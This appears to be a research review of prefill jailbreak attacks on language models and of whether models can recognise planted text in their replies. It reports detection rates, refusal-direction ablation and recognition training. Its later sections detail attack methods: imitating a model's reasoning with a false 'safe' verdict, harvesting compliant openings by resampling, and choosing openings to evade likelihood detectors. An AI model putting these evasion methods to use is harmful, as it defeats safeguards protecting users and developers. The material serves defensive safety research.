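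Another false clue came from a bug in the testing software, which attached hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved transcripts. The tested model could see these tags, but people using the normal viewer could not. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering. On chat transcripts, it attributed the text to someone else 34% of the time with the tags and 10% without them. On software repair transcripts, the rate was slightly lower with the tags, but this may be noise because there were only 47 transcripts. An attacker would not leave such tags in, so any detection rate that depends on them overstates the protection.

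### Replaced turns in the same conversations

Transcripts from different models differ in length, format and success as well as authorship, so the researchers gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from two public collections. They left some versions unaltered and in others replaced one assistant turn with text from another source, usually one of six other models. Each tested model rated from 0 to 100 how likely a given turn was to have come from a different source than the rest.

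They scored the ratings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(replaced > original) + ½ Pr(replaced = original)

A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means perfect separation of altered turns from original ones. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76, Opus 4.5 at 0.75 and GPT-5.2 at 0.66. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements.

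An AUROC of 0.80 is a respectable research result, but a detector that performed at that level would make a weak alarm. If the ratings of original and replaced turns were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flagged 1% of original turns would catch only about 13% of replaced ones. A threshold that flagged 5% of original turns would catch about 33%.

The task also differs from recognising one's own words. The original turns came from public collections, so the tested model had usually written neither the original nor the replacement, and had to notice a break in consistency instead. That ability could help against a forged turn in the middle of a long conversation, but not when the planted text opens the first reply, because the model has no earlier reply to compare it with.

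Opus 4.6 was the best at rating whole turns but among the worst at finding the altered sentences within them. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 marked only one sentence in a turn where it had written none of the 13. A defence that tried to remove only the planted words would often leave most of them in place.

The models hardly ever mentioned tampering without being asked, which is the result that matters most for an attack in progress. The researchers replayed the conversations, asked each model to continue helping, and collected 38,808 continuations. Explicit mentions of tampering stayed below 1% for every model, whether or not a turn had been replaced, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 made any. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the planted turn showed the assistant boasting about fraud. Opus 4.5 replied that these were "not things I would actually say", an objection to the content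 at least as much as to the authorship.

Two of Claude Sonnet 4's replies show how large the gap can be between recognising tampering when asked and reacting to it unprompted. In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had inserted a passage about a software library. Sonnet 4 rated it 100 out of 100 for tampering when asked, but did not mention it when told to continue the conversation. In a casual chat about crime in a neighbourhood, it rated a formal, list-filled replacement at 85 when asked, but adopted the replacement's formal style when told to continue.

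### Tampered reasoning and newer models

Models under attack often produce harmful content in their reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). In a 2025 forum post, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues had already concluded that models seem to rarely notice when their reasoning has been altered.

A model can still recover from tampering that it does not report. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted open-weight models at fixed points in their reasoning on mathematics, science and logic problems and introduced seven kinds of change, some harmless and some meant to mislead. The models generally recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably. Changes early in the reasoning did more damage, and a prefill comes at the very start of a response.

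Expressing doubt seems to have been central to how the models recovered. Most of the changes triggered doubt, which helped the models correct themselves, though it sometimes made their reasoning more than three times as long. Paraphrasing was the exception. When von Recum and colleagues reworded a model's reasoning, the model expressed less doubt and got more answers wrong. In the Claude models, rewording by another model made detection much more likely, so a change of style can apparently help one model notice an alteration but make another question its reasoning less. The two experiments used different models and measures, but they suggest that a defender should not expect an unfamiliar style to trigger a model's usual self-correction.

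Wang and colleagues ask developers to measure recognition before releasing a model. Outsiders cannot fully measure it on models that reject prefills. Do reports that these include Claude 4.6, so Opus 4.6 appears only in the tests with complete earlier turns, and the most recent Claude models tested on the start of an answer are from the 4.5 generation. Recognition may have improved since, as it did between older and newer Claude models in the replacement study, where Claude 3.5 Haiku was barely better than chance.

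## Whether recognition survives a real jailbreak

Wang and colleagues kept harmful content out of their main test to separate recognition from refusal. In a real jailbreak, the planted text is harmful as well as not the model's own, so recognition is hard to tell apart from refusal. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim studied this case in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*. They attacked ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, let each model finish its reply, and then asked the model about that reply.

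### Asking the model after the attack

The 1,085 harmful requests came from four safety benchmarks. Each model answered every request twice, once without a prefill and once with a prefill that an automated search had picked for that model and request. On two of the benchmarks the search nearly always failed, so the researchers used a short generic agreement as the prefill instead.

The next user message asked one of two questions. The intention question, taken from Lindsey, was "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The tampering question was "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The models answered in their own words. A small classifier sorted the answers into those that claimed the reply, by saying it was intended or that nobody had tampered with it, and those that disowned it. On a sample of 200 answers to each question, its labels agreed fairly well with human labels.

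Some models disown nearly everything, so a low claim rate on prefilled replies doesn't show recognition. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the recognition gap:

Δ = P(claim | ordinary reply) − P(claim | prefilled reply)

If disowning a reply counts as raising an alarm, the balanced accuracy that Wang and colleagues report equals (1 + Δ)/2, so a gap (Δ) of 74 points corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 87%.

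The main results cover only the requests where the prefill changed a safety classifier's verdict on the reply. In most of these cases, the ordinary reply was a refusal and the prefilled one was harmful. The gap is therefore largely between what models say about their refusals and what they say about harmful answers. A model that disowned every harmful answer, including those it wrote itself, would score well.

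| Model | Ordinary replies claimed | Prefilled replies claimed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.5% | 6.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.2% | 27.3% | 14.0 |
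| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |

On average, the models claimed 25.3% of prefilled replies as intended. Qwen3-14B did best by a wide margin. The smallest Llama and Qwen models disowned more than nine in ten prefilled replies, but they also disowned about 86% of their ordinary ones, so their answers did little to distinguish the two. Gemma-3-4B was more likely to claim a prefilled reply than one it had written unaided. Larger models did not always do well either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama claimed prefilled and ordinary replies at rates only 4.1 points apart.

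A defender can't know in advance which requests a prefill will affect, so the gap over all 1,085 requests matters too. Qwen3-14B's gap was 41.8 points. Qwen3-32B claimed about 86% of both kinds of reply, so its gap was only 0.1 points. The 33.6 points for Qwen3-32B in the table rest on only 119 requests, which is oddly few given that prefills succeeded on 62% of 584 requests to this model in a later test in the same paper.

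The tampering question gave quite different results. The three larger Qwen models denied tampering almost every time, with or without a prefill, so they had no gap. Qwen3-14B called most of its prefilled replies accidental but still said that nobody had interfered. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did have gaps, of 24.1 and 26.6 points. On one benchmark, Gemma-3-27B reported tampering more often in replies it had written itself than in prefilled ones. Wang and colleagues explained prefill attacks to their models before asking, but the tampering question came without such an explanation, and some models may not think of a prefill as tampering.

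The answers also depended on the character the model was playing. When a system prompt described the assistant as gullible, insecure and eager to please, the intention gap over all the requests fell from 41.8 points to −2.9 for Qwen3-14B and from 27.6 to −0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen models still denied tampering. Developers often give models a personality, so a company that relied on the intention question would have to retest it for each personality.

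### Refusal under another name

Nguyen and colleagues used a model to classify the reasons other models gave for disowning a prefilled reply, across 6,767 answers. The Llama models cited their policies or ethical guidelines in 51% of cases, and the Gemma models cited a failure of their safety protocols in 53%. The Qwen models mostly said they had not intended the reply, without giving a reason (54%), or called it hypothetical (24%). Factual errors, misread requests and quirks of training together made up less than 8% of the reasons in each family.

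Some of these answers did not address the question. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B replied, "I cannot provide information or guidance on illegal or harmful activities". This was a refusal of the original request, one turn late, but the classifier counted it as disowning the reply. Qwen3-4B gave a similar answer, that it does not create explicit or inappropriate content, and the classifier counted that as claiming the reply. So the classifier sometimes had to label answers that contained no statement about intention.

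A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers also tested the connection directly. They removed each model's refusal direction from its parameters:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and W is any parameter matrix whose output the model adds to its running activations. After the edit, none of these matrices can add anything along r. The researchers edited six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters this way and reran the test.

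The gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, it fell mainly because the models started to claim prefilled replies. Across all requests, Llama's claim rate for prefilled replies rose from 29% to 61%, the same as its rate for ordinary replies. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so the edit had not simply broken the models. The evidence from Gemma-3-12B is weaker because the search found no direction that could be removed without also substantially changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, and the model claimed fewer replies of both kinds after the edit.

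Other work gives some idea of what such an edit removes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed a refusal direction at a single layer in three models. Two of them stopped refusing and the third refused about half as often, but a probe could still read moral content from their activations perfectly. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that removing the direction behind safety refusals has little effect on refusals with other causes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, but that removing a direction computed from a mixture of them suppresses refusal broadly. The edited models in the recognition test had therefore lost much of their tendency to object to a harmful reply, but probably not their ability to represent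 it as harmful.

This test is hard to interpret, though, because a model without its refusal direction complies with many harmful requests even when nothing is prefilled. Its ordinary reply may then be as harmful as its prefilled one, and the prefilled agreement may be close to what it would have written anyway. Even a model that was good at recognising foreign text would have less to recognise, so the gap should shrink whether or not refusal and recognition share a mechanism. A cleaner test would show the edited model the replies the original model wrote, and ask about those.

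A control experiment complicates the result further. Nguyen and colleagues made the same edit on the five models that had a clear gap over the full set of requests, but used ten random directions instead of the refusal direction.

| Model | Gap before editing | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed (average of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
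| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing a random direction closed more than half of the gap on four of the five models, and all of it on Qwen3-14B. This is surprising, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a random direction should carry very little information. General knowledge scores hardly changed here either. The most likely explanation is that many small changes to a model can change its answers to the intention question. Gemma-3-27B was the only model where removing the refusal direction closed most of the gap and removing a random one did not. On three of the other models, removing the refusal direction closed the gap further than removing any of the ten random ones. But the collapse of the gap is still much weaker evidence than it would seem without this control.

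The same edit had the opposite effect on a different kind of recognition, making Gemma 3 27B much better at reporting concepts injected into its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports similar results for four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The paper suggests this is because refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, refusal suppresses reports of altered activations, even though it produces many of the reports of unintended replies. The two tests probably measure different abilities.

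### A harmless passage in the wrong place

The most informative control needs no change to the model. For each request, Nguyen and colleagues planted a harmless passage as long as the attacker's prefill. They took the passage from the same model's answer to a general knowledge question, on a topic such as photosynthesis or the printing press. It was foreign to the conversation but contained nothing to refuse. The model should therefore disown the passage if it recognises foreign text, but not if it only objects to harm.

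| Model | Ordinary replies claimed | Harmful prefill claimed | Harmless prefill claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

Qwen3-14B had by far the largest recognition gap of the ten models, yet it claimed to have written an irrelevant passage given in answer to a harmful request as readily as it claimed its own replies. Its apparent recognition depended entirely on the reply being harmful. Measurements of the refusal direction are consistent with this. Just before the two Qwen models answered the follow-up question, the direction was 22% and 9% more active after a prefilled reply than after an ordinary one. The Llama model and both Gemma models showed no such difference.

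The Gemma models denied writing the harmless passage even more often than the harmful one, so refusal alone can't explain their answers. But they may have been checking whether the reply fit the request, rather than recognizing their own writing. A few sentences about photosynthesis obviously don't answer a request for a phishing email, and anyone rereading the conversation could notice that without knowing who wrote them. An attacker's prefill is nearly always on topic, which would explain why the Gemma models did worse against real attacks.

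### Training models to give the right answer

If models recognise attacks poorly, a developer could try to train them to do it better. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with nine of the models, leaving out the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They trained each model to claim its ordinary replies and disown its prefilled ones when asked the intention question. The training adjusted only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the model, and left the rest of the model fixed.

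They compared three training methods. One had the model imitate correct answers it had produced itself, one rewarded correct answers, and one used pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the correct one. They trained on three of the benchmarks, and the results below come from 584 requests in the fourth.

All three methods widened the gap on every model with at least 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 20.7 points to between 63 and 67. Most of the improvement came from ordinary replies. Llama claimed 40% of these as its own before training and 71% to 80% afterwards, while the share of prefilled replies it claimed fell by 3 to 15 points from 19%. So the models mainly learned to claim their own refusals, and only some became much better at disowning attacks.

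Most models also became easier to attack. The table gives the results for the reward-based method, which produced the largest increase. The two judges are the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Change in attack success, smaller judge | Change in attack success, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
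| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.7 | 64.6 | −0.7 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 | 49.5 | +13.5 | +4.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7 | 25.3 | +9.6 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.9 | 70.5 | +5.7 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.6 | 17.1 | +28.6 | +23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 6.0 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Gemma-3-27B's attack success rate rose by 28.6 points, from 39.6% to 68.2%, but this isn't typical. With the larger judge, no other model's rate rose by more than 6.5 points under any of the methods, and the smallest of these changes could be noise. Still, the rate rose in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and method, which is hard to attribute to chance. The training was meant to help models recognise attacks, but it did not make them more resistant.

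How much this matters depends on how the defender uses the answer. Suppose a company asks the intention question after every reply and withholds any reply the model denies intending. The share of attacks that get through is roughly the attack success rate times the claim rate for prefilled replies, assuming the claim rate is the same for successful and failed attacks. For Gemma-3-27B, that is 39.6% × 42.0%, or about 17%, before training. After the reward-based training it is 68.2% × 35.4%, or about 24%, so the company would be worse off. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method based on pairs of answers lowers the share from about 11% to about 2%. Someone running the model at home can skip the check, so only the attack success rate matters in that case.

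Even in the good case, the company would need to know how often the model wrongly flags its own replies to harmless requests as text it didn't write. The experiment doesn't measure this, since every request in it was harmful. Mistakes matter more with harmless requests because withholding a cooking recipe would annoy people, while withholding a refusal does no damage.

The training did not carry over to the tampering question either. Llama-3.1-8B's gap on that question fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, and Gemma-3-12B's fell from 21.2 to between 13.2 and 16.4. Gemma-3-27B had already been more likely to report tampering in its own replies, and this got worse. The models seem to have learned how to answer one question, since learning to tell which text was theirs should have improved their answers to both.

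### Why the side effect might occur

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the side effect comes from shared parameters. To answer the follow-up question, the model has to process the prefilled text before it with the same parameters it uses to continue a prefill. Training that changes the answer therefore also changes the continuation, even though the training never scored the continuation. They also suggest that the signal and refusal are closely tied, so trying to strengthen one may disturb the other. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

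A simpler possibility is that almost any further training undoes some of a model's safety training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, saw a similar side effect and attributed it partly to this. They trained seven models to report when someone had added a concept's pattern to their activations, a technique called steering. The best model detected 95.5% of the added patterns for concepts it had not seen in training, and none of the models raised a false alarm on unaltered activations. But all five models tested on factual questions became easier to steer towards a wrong answer. Steering Gemma 2 9B produced the intended wrong answer 40% of the time, up from 14% before the training. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%, although half of the training examples were ordinary instructions.

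General wear from training explains the prefill experiment less well. Without a prefill, training changed the rate of harmful replies by at most 5.3 points in either direction for models with at least 8 billion parameters. The damage appeared mainly when someone else had written the opening of the reply. General wear could still be the cause, because refusals after the first few tokens are already fragile and might be the first to weaken. Training the same adapters on an unrelated task would help settle the question, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a control.

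They trained only small adapters, and they suggest that training all of a model's parameters could widen the gap further and reduce the side effect. They also didn't search for the best learning rates. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the most capable models, and all the requests were in English. The results show that training recognition with small adapters can backfire, but not whether a developer with full control of training could do better.

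### Noticing afterwards and noticing in time

In all of these experiments, the question came after the harmful reply was complete. By then the model could read up to 2,048 tokens of its own text, much of it plainly harmful. A model under attack has only the request and the planted opening to judge from, and Kwon's experiments suggest that it has to change course within the next few words.

A verdict that comes afterwards is also too late to change what the model did. G. and Lindsey's Llama model made the comparison only when it gave its report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa similarly thought that training had given their steering detectors an internal signal they could put into words, but that nothing fed this signal back into the rest of the reply. They suggest training models to answer correctly despite the interference, instead of only reporting it.

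A company that relies on late recognition has to hold back the whole reply until the model has answered the question, so users would wait for the full text instead of watching it appear. *Any-Depth Alignment* tests an alternative that checks the reply partway through. At regular points, the software inserts the tokens that open an assistant turn and lets the model write up to 20 more. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards them and continues. This catches an attack while the reply is still being written, but it works by prompting the model for a new refusal of harmful content, so the model never has to work out who wrote the opening.

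## Attackers who choose openings the model finds likely

Researchers wrote most of the prefills described so far to make a model comply, without trying to evade detection. An attacker who knew about the defence would try to evade it. The fifth premise of the recognition defence is that such an attacker cannot easily remove the difference between planted text and the model's own. This premise is false if an opening the model would be likely to write can still lead to a harmful answer.

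### The least an opening can cost

If a model almost never gives a harmful answer, it must also almost never write an opening that usually leads to one. The following calculation, which comes from no published study, turns this into a limit on the attacker. Let P(harm) be the probability that the model answers a request harmfully with no prefill, P(s) the probability that its reply starts with the opening s, and q the probability of a harmful answer once the reply has started with s. Writing s and then complying is one way to give a harmful answer, so

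P(s) · q ≤ P(harm), and therefore P(s) ≤ P(harm) / q

Suppose P(harm) is one in a million and the attacker wants an opening that works half the time. The model can then write that opening in at most two of every million replies, so the opening's surprisal is at least 18.9 bits for this request, however the attacker words it.

An attacker who is willing to make more attempts can use an opening that works less often, and such an opening can be more probable under the model. Each halving of the success rate lowers the opening's minimum surprisal by one bit.

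| How often the opening leads to a harmful answer | Least surprisal it can have |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 18.9 bits |
| 1 time in 100 | 13.3 bits |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 6.6 bits |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 0 bits |

In the last row, the attacker plants no opening and asks a million times. The minimum surprisal is also much lower for a model that refuses less reliably. If the model complies once in 100 attempts, an opening that works half the time can have a surprisal of as little as 5.6 bits.

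A company could estimate this minimum for its own model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure P(harm) without waiting for rare events. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, U, draw k replies from it, and weight each reply by how much likelier the real model was to write it:

P(harm) ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · P_M(yᵢ | x) / U(yᵢ | x)

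The variable h is 1 if a judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repeated sampling. In one variant, the unsafe version writes the first few tokens and the real model writes the rest, which is the structure of a prefill attack.

### Why the cost need not show

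The minimum applies to the opening's total surprisal, but a likelihood test checks for more surprisal than the model's own text would have. An ordinary passage of 100 tokens, at 1 bit per token, has 100 bits of surprisal, about five times the 18.9-bit minimum, even though none of its tokens is unusual. Length causes the same problem in safety testing. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) defines a search for any harmful reply that a model would give with sufficient likelihood, and the threshold has to depend on length because a sequence's probability falls exponentially as it gets longer.

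Whether a compliant opening has more surprisal than expected depends on how the model comes to refuse. Suppose a model complies about once in a million attempts, and its first token determines whether it refuses. A compliant first token then has a surprisal of about 20 bits, while the expected surprisal is almost zero, so the test detects it easily.

The second model makes 20 wording choices, each equally likely to go either way, and complies only if all 20 go toward compliance. This also happens about once in a million replies. An attacker who plants all 20 compliant choices adds 1 bit of surprisal at each, which equals the entropy there, so the excess is zero at every choice and remains zero however it is added up. The estimate that a compliant opening adds log₂ N bits of excess therefore holds for the first model but not the second.

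Most chat models seem closer to the first. Llama-2's refusals, for example, nearly always open with the same stock phrases, which gives a likelihood test a chance of working. Reasoning models may be closer to the second, because they can write many sentences before they refuse or comply, and perhaps no single sentence determines which they do. No published study appears to have measured this.

Comparing the second model with its base version would still work, because the comparison tests for text that a compliant model would write, whether or not that text is improbable. If the base version made the compliant choice 90% of the time, each choice would add 0.85 bits to the score, or about 17 bits in all.

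The same reasoning leads to a test that is close to perfect, at least in principle. Take every opening of a given length from which the model complies with probability q or more. A reply can start with only one of them, so their probabilities add up, and together they still cannot exceed the limit:

Σ P(s) ≤ P(harm) / q

With the numbers above, the model starts at most two replies in a million with one of these openings. A test that flagged exactly these openings would catch every opening that works at least half the time and flag at most two genuine replies in a million to the same request. By Ville's inequality, this limit on false alarms holds even if the test checks again after every token.

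But such a test has to predict whether the model would comply from this point on, which means judging content. A company could run the test by letting the model continue the opening several times and checking the results for harm. If the opening works half the time, five continuations will include a harmful one 97% of the time. The test would correctly allow an opening brace or a bracketed "Sherlock Holmes", and it would treat a planted agreement the same as a genuine one, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the opening. A company that can judge trial continuations can judge the real reply in the same way, so it is hard to see what recognition would add.

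An attacker could respond with openings that work less often. If an opening leads to harm only once in 100 attempts, five trial continuations will reveal the harm about 5% of the time. However, the attacker would then need about 100 attempts to succeed.

### Openings the model wrote itself

An attacker may not need to write the opening, because they can sample the model repeatedly until it complies and use the start of that reply. This takes 100 attempts on average if the model complies 1% of the time, and a million if it complies once in a million. The opening then has the style and surprisal of genuine model text.

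If the whole reply is harmful, the attacker already has the answer and doesn't need a prefill to get it. The attacker might still plant its opening to get a longer answer, or to make the same request to a company-hosted copy of the model.

Struppek and colleagues made each request to DeepSeek-R1 115 times without a prefill, and the model answered 83% of the requests harmfully at least once. If every request had the same chance of success, that would correspond to about 1.5% per attempt. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also had high rates without a prefill, as did smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused more consistently. An attacker can therefore collect compliant openings that DeepSeek-R1 wrote itself with little effort, and could use them to reduce the excess surprisal to whatever is normal for the model.

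Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. They compared these with the single reply the model gives when it always chooses its most probable next token.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one reply | In at least one of 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
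| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many replies, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly called one safe reply in 10,000 harmful, about 63% of requests would be falsely counted as successful attacks. The judge must have made mistakes less often than that on Olmo's replies, because Olmo's figure is only 17.9%, but its error rate may differ between models.

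In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A check for refusal phrases found at least one compliant answer to every request. Two other automatic judges found one for 80% and 50% of the requests, and manual inspection found one for about 42%. Some of the false successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Even by the manual figure, an attacker with 100 attempts per request and no jailbreak technique would get a real answer to about two requests in five.

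Averages hide how much requests differ. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that the model has never answered harmfully is then roughly

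C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is small if many requests have a chance of success close to zero. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the number of requests that still hold out. The attacker therefore gets the easy requests almost immediately and may never get the hardest ones. For Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, most requests produced nothing harmful in 10,000 replies, so on those requests the model's own samples are an expensive source of openings.

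An attacker can generate ten thousand short replies from a model with 8 billion parameters at home with only modest computing power, but a company that hosts a model could notice that many attempts.

### The attacker often writes the prompt too

All these probabilities depend on what comes before the reply, so text the model wrote in one conversation can stand out when an attacker copies it into another where the model would not have written it. G. and Lindsey planted openings about haggis and other topics, each taken from Llama's most probable answer to a question on that topic. When these openings followed a more open question, Llama still often reported them as prefilled.

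In a prefill attack, though, the attacker usually controls the request as well, and often the system prompt. G. and Lindsey had Llama write text under each of eight personas, such as a pirate or a scientist, and then read it under each of the others. Llama's entropy, its uncertainty about what comes next, was lowest when the two personas matched. Entropy is related to the surprisal of the planted text but isn't the same, though the result still suggests that an attacker could use the system prompt to make a planted style fit.

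The prompt also changes the minimum surprisal an opening needs to succeed at a given rate. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without intending to attack the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A rewording that makes compliance 1,000 times as likely lowers the minimum by about 10 bits. If the prompt alone makes the model comply half the time, the minimum for an opening that also succeeds half the time is zero, and the attack no longer needs a prefill. Between these extremes, both the prompt and the prefill make compliance more likely, and a test that scores the opening measures only the prefill's contribution.

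A company could score each opening as if it followed the request without the surrounding instructions. This would catch some attackers who write prompts to make their openings likely, but it would also flag more honest customers, whose prefills are probable because of those instructions. For example, a model told to answer in JSON is quite likely to begin with a brace, but the same brace looks suspicious without the instruction.

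### Choosing openings for success and likelihood

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) selects openings partly by how likely the model is to write them, though for a different purpose. Many automated jailbreaks search for a prompt that makes the model start its reply with a fixed sentence agreeing to the request. Zhu, Amos and colleagues argue that this sentence is a poor target because models often write it and then give an incomplete or unrealistic answer. The sentence can also be unnatural for the model being attacked, which makes the search harder. Llama-3, for instance, typically starts with "Here" rather than "Sure".

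They replaced the fixed sentence with openings chosen separately for each model and request. An opening planted at the start of the reply should lead to a complete and realistic harmful answer, which they tested by having the model continue each candidate 25 times. The model should also already find the opening fairly likely, which they measured with negative log-likelihood, or surprisal in different units.

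The criteria often conflict, because longer openings succeed more often but are less likely. Zhu and colleagues combined them in a weighted sum, which amounts to choosing the opening with the highest value of

w · log q + log P(s)

If both terms followed the same prompt and w were 1, this would be the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the opening and then complies. It could not exceed log P(harm), by the limit derived above. But Zhu and colleagues set w to 20. At that weight, the method would accept an opening about a million times less likely if that opening doubled the success rate. They were looking for openings that work, whereas an attacker worried about a likelihood test would choose a much lower weight.

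The searches succeeded more often with the new openings. On 50 requests from AdvBench, a search that wrote the whole prompt for Llama-3 succeeded 14.1% of the time with the standard sentence and 79.5% with the selected opening. When the search could only add 40 tokens to the end of the request, success rose from 16.4% to about 70%. On Gemma-2, success rose from 7.4% to 51.2% when the search wrote the whole prompt. The gain on Llama-3.1 was smaller, from 47.0% to 58.9%.

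These figures don't show how much likelihood itself contributed, since the selected openings also scored well on the first criterion. A simpler comparison, which comes closer to isolating likelihood, replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" in the standard sentence for Llama-3. This made the sentence consistently easier for the search to produce and raised the success rate. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose openings that suit the model even when no detector is running.

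In these attacks the model writes the opening itself in response to the attacker's prompt, so even a perfect detector of foreign text would correctly accept it. The study did not test whether the selected openings would get past a detector if an attacker planted them in the model's response.

Newer models often wrote the standard sentence and then failed to give a real answer, so Zhu and colleagues also suspect that developers had trained these models against it. If so, the training did not carry over well to other openings. Training a model to recognise examples of planted openings could fail in the same way.

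### Openings that imitate the model's reasoning

Struppek and colleagues tried imitation on the two models that had best resisted prefills in their reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B usually begins its reasoning with a short assessment of whether its rules allow the request. The researchers looked at its assessments of borderline requests outside their test set, then wrote a prefill that imitated them but rated the request as safe. They did not refine the wording extensively.

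This one strategy succeeded on 92.2% of requests, about the same rate as the best attack that skipped the reasoning. It lowered the model's score on mathematics problems by 4.8 percentage points, much less than nearly all of those attacks did. The model's harmful answers averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 under those attacks.

A similar prefill imitating Qwen3-Next Thinking's reasoning succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 percentage points more than the best strategy not tailored to the model. Ending the reasoning immediately after the prefill raised the success rate to 83.8%.

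These results fit the idea that models resist text that does not sound like them, but the tailored prefills also contained a verdict that the request was safe. A model that normally acts on such verdicts may have acted on this one whatever its style. Separating the effects of verdict and style would require a prefill with the same verdict in a different style, which the study doesn't report. When Wang and colleagues separated them on harmless questions, style affected how well the Claude models detected text they had not written, but hardly affected whether they resisted it. If this holds for harmful requests, Struppek and colleagues' attack worked mostly because of the verdict, and the style would matter mainly if someone asked the model about the text afterwards.

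Imitation defeats that kind of question, as Wang and colleagues found when they based planted answers on five genuine replies. To write their prefills, Struppek and colleagues needed to see little more than some of the model's ordinary output.

A likelihood test might do better against the imitation of GPT-OSS. The model should assign fairly high probability to most of a routine assessment, but if it is nearly certain to reject a request about chemical weapons, it should assign very low probability to the word that declares the request safe. The attack's improbability would then be concentrated in that word, where a test on single tokens or short windows could detect it. An attacker could try to avoid this by leading up to the verdict gradually, as in the second imaginary model. Neither the test nor the evasion seems to have been tried.

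If an open-weight model gets better at recognising text it didn't write, attackers may just switch to another method, such as editing its parameters. Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of three models that had been edited in this way to remove refusals. With five attempts per request and no prefill, these versions gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests. A language model judge preferred the edited Qwen3-Next models' answers to those from prefill attacks about nine times in ten, but for GPT-OSS it preferred the prefilled answers.

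### How other detectors fare against attackers who know them

No published study appears to have tested a prefill detector against an adaptive attacker. The closest evidence comes from detectors that examine prompts, or the documents and tool results that a model reads. Designing those detectors is harder in one respect, because a model's refusals limit how probable a planted opening can be but not how probable an attacker's prompt can be.

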